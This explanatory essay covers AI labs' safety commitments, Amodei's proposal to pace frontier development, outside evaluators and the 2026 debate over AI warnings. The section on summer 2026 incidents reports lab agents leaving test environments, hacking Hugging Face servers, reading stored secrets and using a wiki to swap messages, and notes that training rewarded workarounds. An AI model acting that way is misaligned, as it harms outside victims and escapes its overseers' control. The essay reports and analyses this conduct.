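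Opinions differ on whether this counts as a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside Anthropic, recalls that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. It also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless. The defence is right about the policy's terms, but if a company may drop a promise whenever its rivals don't follow, the public can't rely on that promise in a race, which is when it matters.

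The promises that replaced the pause apply to models able to do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff, or to speed up AI progress dramatically:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead:* it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- *Every close competitor has strong safeguards:* it will match or exceed them, and delay development until it does.
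- *One competitor has a better safeguard that is no more costly to adopt:* it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

This is close to how a lab should behave in an assurance game, where each lab is willing to be careful if it is sure the others will be. But Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" about its competitors, and the existing channels between labs provide little of it. The list also contains no firm promise for the most likely dangerous case, in which a rival with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

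Anthropic now also sets itself public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, an in-house method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bounty programme. The method had to work against the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic set and marked this test itself, but it had named the target and date in advance, so outsiders could have noticed a failure, which they could not do for most of the 2023 promises.

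### The accord on election deepfakes

At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, technology companies promised to combat AI-generated audio, video and images that impersonate candidates or mislead people about how to vote. They made eight commitments, including one to be open with the public about their policies. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) followed up on all 27 signatories.

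The companies had three chances to report on their progress. About 85 per cent gave at least some information to Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded all three times. Across all the responses, the companies addressed an average of 66 per cent of the commitments. X, the social network, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific action they had taken.

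The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted the companies' claims as true, the opposite bias from the White House study, in which Wang and colleagues gave no credit without public documents. Even so, it found many answers too vague to show that a company had kept its word. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but that doesn't show that the accord worked. The response rates are more informative, because they show that companies were much more willing to answer a powerful senator than to use the website they had set up for the purpose.

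### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

A common explanation for this record is that companies keep promises that also serve their business. In the White House scores, all 16 companies published what their models could do, which also advertises the models, but only five published their safety evaluations. The explanation also fits how the labs treated the promise to pause, because a lab that paused alone would lose customers to its rivals.

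Commercial interest explains other results less well. Companies have good reason to protect their model weights, which are expensive to produce, yet weight security scored lowest. The most likely explanation is that the study measured disclosure, and a company gains from protecting its weights but not from describing how it does so. Bounties also serve a company's interests, since they are a cheap way to find flaws before an attacker does, yet they scored only 34 per cent. But they may work against those interests too, because a company that pays people to report jailbreaks will receive many embarrassing reports, some about flaws it won't know how to fix.

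This explanation can also be applied too easily, because almost any promise a company keeps will improve its reputation, and so a commercial motive can always be found afterwards. It is more useful to ask beforehand how hard a promise will be to keep, whether outsiders will notice if the company breaks it, and whether the difficulty depends on what rivals do. Publishing a framework is easy, and anyone can see whether a company has done it. Even so, about four in ten of the original Seoul signatories missed the deadline for a finished one. A promise to pause is far harder to keep when rivals continue, and outsiders may not even know that a lab has reached the point where it promised to stop.

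Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that a promise can still change what a company does when the cost is moderate. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical questions to comply with its own policy, at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because staff who wanted the filters could point to the policy and its deadline. Anthropic later predicted that the next safety levels might cost much more, and dropped its promise to meet them.

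Companies also sometimes accept large costs they never promised to bear. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.4 of its policy, which was still in force at the time (Anthropic, 2026), allowed such a pause but required one only if Anthropic judged that it was clearly ahead or that all its close competitors had strong safeguards it had yet to match.

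## Why did rival companies call for a slowdown in September 2026, and what followed?

On 12 September 2026, leading figures from four rival labs said AI development should slow down. Models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned in protest at the race. By early December, Anthropic had brought outside evaluators into its offices, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back. But the labs also released several new models that autumn, and they were still arguing about how to measure the speed of development.

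### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems, the models left the test environment and attacked real systems. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). They also reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account at a third service. They got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that OpenAI uses to watch for intruders. Part of the OpenAI break-in began on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it was under attack.

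In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said that about two months before the breach, an internal team had noticed agents going onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which can teach them to do it again.

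In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Google had disclosed a similar incident by the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American newspaper investigation. So Amodei had some grounds for asking every lab to behave as if the attack had been its own.

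Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes an earlier episode that OpenAI kept quiet about until researchers found it. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap messages. The company became more open after the call for a slowdown, disclosing six more incidents within days under a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended (The New York Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026)).

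The most damaging account came out on 29 September, too late to have prompted the call for a slowdown. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra precautions followed. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and had already slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). If the newspaper described the emails accurately, they are an unusually direct example of a release date overriding caution.

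### Coxon's resignation

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees supported him publicly, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

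Coxon's complaint was hard to dismiss as one company's propaganda against another, because he had worked for both and blamed both. It also reached Washington at an awkward time, less than two months before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

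### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, and Coxon was not one of them. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and going from 41 servers to the entire internet is a very large step.

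Amodei also had to explain why he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others were calling for a pause. He said researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or hack anything, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could do both, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable for research on the models, but it applies less to inspection, legislation and talks with other governments, all of which take years to arrange and could have started sooner.

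His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each lab lets in a team of outsiders, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
- *Coordination among labs in democracies.* The labs agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Competition law makes parts of this risky without the government's help.
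- *Agreements with authoritarian governments.* The United States and its allies seek whatever limits they can verify, above all with China.

Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, ABC News reported. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Getting rival powers to test their models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. Amodei compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. He thinks a country gives up little by slowing from extremely fast to merely fast. The comparison is weaker on verification, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than software improvements.

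### How much slowing China allows

The plan's second step depends on its third. Amodei, who had China mainly in mind, wrote that democracies can slow their AI development only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian rivals allows. If American labs slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

In Gan's model, a leader that is six months ahead can stop for about twelve months before its follower catches up, or slow down for longer. A six-month lead could therefore give the labs roughly the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants. A lead of two or three months would allow much less time, and the labs would then need an agreement with China before they could slow down for long.

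Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country could lead in only some capabilities, or for only a few months. Bauschard asks how a slight advantage in models would become military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

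These are good questions, and the last is the most uncomfortable for Amodei, because his own essay is about losing control. If a lab that races to stay ahead of China is likely to lose control of its AI, the lead isn't worth much. But Bauschard's doubts don't remove the limit in practice, because American politicians worry about a Chinese lead whether or not anyone has shown exactly how it would hurt them, and few are likely to support a slowdown that gives up the US lead.

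This step has advanced a little. In November Amodei welcomed the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also wants to keep restricting exports to China. Those restrictions may lengthen the American lead, and so the time available for pacing, but they may also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei's essay appeared at ten in the morning, Washington time. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven in the evening Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

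The three men endorsed a slowdown without naming a speed, a date or a model that they would hold back, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, who argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government.

Altman also told Fortune that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay postpones a great deal of money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a message on social media. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI was under investigation for hacking and so had other reasons to put off meeting new investors. Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August. Anthropic went on preparing its own share offering,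 and Karpf concluded that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

### The evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out the first step within about a month. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)).

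Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

The right to publish is slightly narrower than Amodei first suggested. In September he promised that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) explains that under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto a report but can make METR remove information in categories fixed in advance. These include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may tell the public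 that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

The first big test came on 5 November, when METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Anthropic used its right of removal to take out "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

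For this report Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. This is most likely because the work began two months before the new terms. Anthropic's stated purpose was to keep back information that could speed up other developers, which is a fair reason if the aim is to slow the industry down. Withholding that information also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers of the published report can't tell how much evidence was removed for each purpose.

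METR used its freedom to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In an August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that there was little risk of its models dangerously accelerating AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Based on the evidence and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026)). If she is right, the conditional promises that replaced Anthropic's old pledge to pause now apply.

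Inspection of this kind can find problems that a pre-release test would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Some dangers also lie in a company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use of a model or staff who respond badly to an alarm. OpenAI's staff received an alarm on 27 June and let the test run. Apollo has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it has been moving towards this kind of work, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

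Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer. METR reported in October that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

Altman's quick promise is some evidence for what Amodei calls the "race to the top". In the second part of his essay, published in November, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. This is plausible for practices that rivals can easily copy, such as providing a few desks for evaluators. Slowing down is a much greater sacrifice, and a rival can gain by not doing the same.

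### Did anything slow down?

Companies delayed some models and withheld others. By August, OpenAI was delaying its Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices. 凤凰网 reported that by the end of September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

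AI companies showed little sign of slowing down between those two announcements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It set a record on an index that combines many tests of ability, and the research group Epoch AI wrote in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the result beat the earlier trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis covered in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, but Google's releases showed no slowdown.

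Releases are also a poor measure of pace, because companies use their strongest models internally before anyone can buy them. METR tried to measure progress directly in its November report, and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was unsure. When it included models from every developer, the estimated rate fell to 1.4 times the earlier one. The difference arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

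Nearly all of that period came before the call for a slowdown, so METR's figures aren't evidence that the call failed. They show how much progress a pacing agreement would have to hold back, and why Anthropic's pause, though it may be welcome, could do little to slow AI. A lab that stops selling new models can still use them to build better ones, which is the process that worried Amodei in September.

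Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Instead, he proposes a law based on five principles. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let in embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would pace progress at the frontier more generally. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but outsiders have been able to read results only from the evaluators. A company would find the last two principles much harder to adopt alone, because it would have to decide what speed was safe and accept that its rivals might not do the same.

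### Can perplexity measure the speed of AI?

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tried to make pacing measurable. They proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that this idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

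Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the next two words of a text are "kettle boiled", and a model gave "kettle" a probability of 1/2 and "boiled" a probability of 1/8. Multiplying them gives 1/16. Because there are two words, the typical probability per word is the square root of that, or 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, which is 4, so the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

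perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would presumably be a minimum perplexity. A lab whose new model fell below it would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. This approach is attractive because an evaluator could run the same hidden text through every lab's model and get one number for each, with little room to dispute the calculation.

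Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable. A model's skill at using tools or working through a long task depends heavily on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for successful attempts. This training can make a model far more capable without making it any better at predicting the next word of ordinary text.

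Kaplan's second objection was that labs could easily game the measure. A company under a limit wants a worse score, and making a model worse at predicting text is much easier than making it better. For instance, the company could train the model to answer questions well while letting it get worse at predicting other writing.

The third objection is the most serious, because a limit on perplexity could push labs toward more dangerous training. A lab that can't improve its model's predictions without hitting the limit will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't capture. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that rewards during training may have encouraged its agents to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. The limit might therefore slow the safer part of training and speed up the part that may have contributed to the attack.

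Kaplan is probably right that perplexity alone won't do, but the results of broader measures can depend heavily on how the data are analysed. The index behind METR's estimate covers many more skills, and Anthropic's acceleration came out anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on METR's method. Returning to its old pace would hardly affect the company if the lowest figure is right, but would mean slowing down by about two thirds if the highest is. Labs that disagreed about the method could each honestly say that they were keeping to a speed limit.

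In the exchange, one company published a measure of its models' ability so that its rivals could discuss a common limit, which has seldom happened through the existing channels between labs. Sharing this measure helps the companies negotiate, but it could also show them how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge makes a race more dangerous when rivals dislike each other enough.

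### Karpf's objection and the best reply to it

Karpf argued in September that none of this monitoring would work without government backing. He relied partly on *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that it has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

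METR's conduct since then answers part of this. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August (METR). So it doesn't need a lab's money to pay its staff, though this doesn't settle the question of friendships. METR also said publicly that its host might have crossed a warning threshold and had removed most of the best evidence, whereas Arthur Andersen, Karpf's example of a captured auditor, is not known for similar disclosures.

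Evaluators can make penalties possible even if they can't impose them. Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission to hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause, and mentions its former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could be much more aggressive. But an agency has to know what happened before it can act. Alabama's attorney general could investigate OpenAI because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion. If the next incident stays inside a lab's own network, an evaluator with a company laptop and the right to publish may be the only outsider who learns of it.

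The alternative is to rely on a company's own employees, who are in a weaker position than METR's staff. OpenAI's executives set aside the two employees' warnings. In October, three people whom OpenAI had dismissed said it had punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A lab can't fire METR's staff, and if it made them leave, METR could tell the public.

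Karpf is still right that publicity has limits. Anthropic had no obligation to act on METR's finding. It paused its releases 25 days later, but we can only guess whether METR influenced that decision, and a company that disliked such a finding could have carried on. Amodei doesn't really dispute this, since he wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Karpf disagrees with him more deeply about who should design that requirement, because Karpf doesn't trust the AI industry to shape its own regulation.

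## Are public warnings about AI scaremongering?

In May 2023 more than 350 AI executives, researchers and others signed a one-sentence warning. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google because of his fears about AI. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the statement, said it was short because experts disagreed about the details of the danger and what to do about it, and because a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message.

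Gizmodo immediately suspected a commercial motive. It argued that regulation benefits big companies because it raises costs for small rivals, gives the big companies an excuse when critics complain, and can prevent stricter state laws. Altman had just asked Congress to create an AI agency, but he had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU over its proposed AI rules, a threat he later withdrew.

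The quarrel resumed in September 2026 on a much larger scale. "Scaremongering" can mean that a warning is false, that the speaker doesn't believe it, that the speaker profits from it, or that it does more harm than good. These charges need separate answers, because a speaker can sincerely believe a false warning or profit from a true one. The critics are right that nobody can calculate the odds of catastrophe and that the labs could gain from some of the rules they want. They have much less evidence that the speakers don't believe their own warnings, or that the warnings have stopped companies from cooperating.

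### The case against alarm

Huang's best argument is about evidence. When the podcaster Ezra Klein cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would cause societal collapse, Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess".

Huang also thinks the predictions do harm. He thinks they may discourage young people from going to college by convincing them that AI will take their jobs, and may push governments to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm" instead of actual harm. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, reports that Huang compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. Huang wants AI companies to have their engineers work on safety and to be held responsible for any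 damage under existing law, which he suspects the labs want to escape. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said in the CBS interview that Hong covered in September.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, challenged the labs over their warnings. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products.

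A lab that believes its own warnings has a reason to slow down at once. If it keeps racing while asking Washington for an approval process, it invites suspicion of regulatory capture, because a large company can afford tests and lawyers that would bankrupt a start-up.

Trump made the charge of scaremongering more crudely. In six posts on 14 September, he called himself "the Hoax Buster", compared fear of AI to the Russia investigation and to warnings about climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley were already calling the panic manufactured. Sacks had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections.

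Trump did ask one good question, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026): why would AI companies want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy"? Its premise conflicts with the charge of regulatory capture, because if the rules would ruin the labs, the labs aren't asking for them in order to make money.

Huang is more moderate than his most famous line suggests. His "0% chance" referred to the world ending by 2030, and he calls concerns about AI safety legitimate. On 14 September he took a call from Trump on stage and let the president tell the audience that the danger was a hoax. But he also praised Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, for "great courage". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports Huang's view that a company should slow down or stop if its own people think it is "out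 of control". The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) adds that he rejected the idea that companies must choose between fast innovation and safety, and that he wanted organisations to take whistleblowers seriously internally.

### The case for speaking out

Internal warnings failed at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Labs also know things outsiders can't find out, because they use and test models long before anyone else sees them. Voters and legislators have to judge the danger from the companies' advertising if the people with this knowledge speak only to their managers.

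Silence would also mislead the public about what AI developers believe. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety lead who supported Coxon, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to The State of AI, he added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment means finding a way to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend. A company whose staff believed this would be hard to defend if it told customers only about its product's benefits.

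Some of the people who gave warnings acted against their own interests. Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic, and Hubinger wrote his message while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A warning is better evidence when the person giving it stands to lose by it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. If executives would issue warnings 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real, and 60 per cent of the time when it wasn't (because warnings make good publicity), hearing one should raise the listener's estimate only to about 14 per cent. If a researcher would resign in protest half the time when the danger was real but only 5 per cent of the time when it wasn't, a resignation should raise the estimate from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

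These numbers are invented, and the second pair may favor Coxon too much. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so some of its employees might resign in protest even if the danger were small. His resignation is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right.

People who warn about AI can also dislike doomerism. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. He uses "doomerism" more broadly, to mean thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". In his account, some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and provoked a backlash that left the issue polarised and gridlocked. He wants people to admit uncertainty, stick to facts and ask for limited rules until there is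 evidence for stronger ones.

Eight months later he predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. By his own standard this is better than a general prophecy of doom, because he tied it to a specific incident and gave a date. People can check in September 2027 whether any model came close. But he said only that it could happen, so he could still claim to have been right if it doesn't.

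### Are the warnings true?

The best-known estimates are about different events:

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | 0% | The world ending by 2030 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causing societal collapse |
| Amodei | 10–25% | AI destroying humanity |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI killing everyone within a decade |

Huang's claim about 2030 is compatible with Hubinger's about 2036. None of the four figures, including Huang's, comes from a calculation that other people could repeat. Zero is the boldest estimate of the four because it leaves no room for error.

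A government doesn't need an exact figure to take precautions. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 10 per cent. The critics' best reply is that when the possible loss is everyone's life, this reasoning seems to justify any measure, even if the probability is tiny and only a guess. Amodei partly accepts this. He rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity is at stake, mainly because it leads to backlash, and he concedes that people who are sceptical of the risks may turn out to be right.

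Huang calls the doomers' track record "horrible". Anyone who expected a catastrophe by now was wrong, but most of the people in the table did not expect one. Their smaller predictions are a fairer test. In 2026 an AI agent broke out of a test and attacked the computers of an outside company, Hugging Face, a kind of harm that was still hypothetical in 2023.

That example also shows the weakness in Huang's comparison with cars. Manufacturers made cars safer by learning from accidents, and no single accident was large enough to prevent the next improvement. Regulating only actual harm makes sense for AI if its worst accidents will also be small enough to learn from. People who fear extinction think one accident might be too large for that, and experience with smaller accidents can't show in advance whether they are right.

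### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm?

The labs have several possible motives for warning about AI. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models above a certain amount of computing power, so it would exempt small companies but cover any newcomer that grew into a serious rival. Warnings can also advertise a company's product by presenting it as powerful. Karpf observes that while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

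Nvidia benefits when people are not alarmed about AI. Its shares fell 3.4 per cent on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending on AI. If Huang would call the danger nonsense whether or not it was real, listeners learn very little when he does.

Nvidia can also profit from alarm. At a conference in early September, Huang suggested that firms selling protection against hackers benefit when people are afraid of AI. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said. On 28 September Nvidia launched its own safety platform, which keeps AI agents in isolated environments and stops those that try to leave. One of its executives said it could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The platform may be excellent, and it would be unfair to dismiss it because Nvidia profits from it. It would be just as unfair to dismiss the labs' warnings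 because the labs may profit from them.

Both sides have something to gain, so their conduct is more informative than their motives. Sacks's challenge is about conduct, but a lab can fail it and still be sincere, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma races even if it dreads the outcome. A lab that keeps racing while asking for a law that would bind everyone may be pursuing regulatory capture, or it may be acting as a frightened competitor would. Anthropic eventually met part of the challenge when it paused its releases in November without a waiver or a new law.

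### What Anthropic told its investors

*The State of AI* argued in September that talk of extinction had done Anthropic very little harm for five years, because it set the company apart as the careful one. Such talk carries more legal risk in a share prospectus, which officers and directors sign and which investors can sue over if it misleads them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would handle "we might cause the end of civilization" as a risk factor.

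Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, which might make it harder for the company to measure how well they are aligned. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports another warning, that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

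The length of the list is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's technology is. Lawyers like to include every danger they can think of, because investors can't easily accuse a company of hiding a risk it disclosed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares several technology companies and finds 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody expects to cause a global catastrophe, has the second-highest count, at 50,400.

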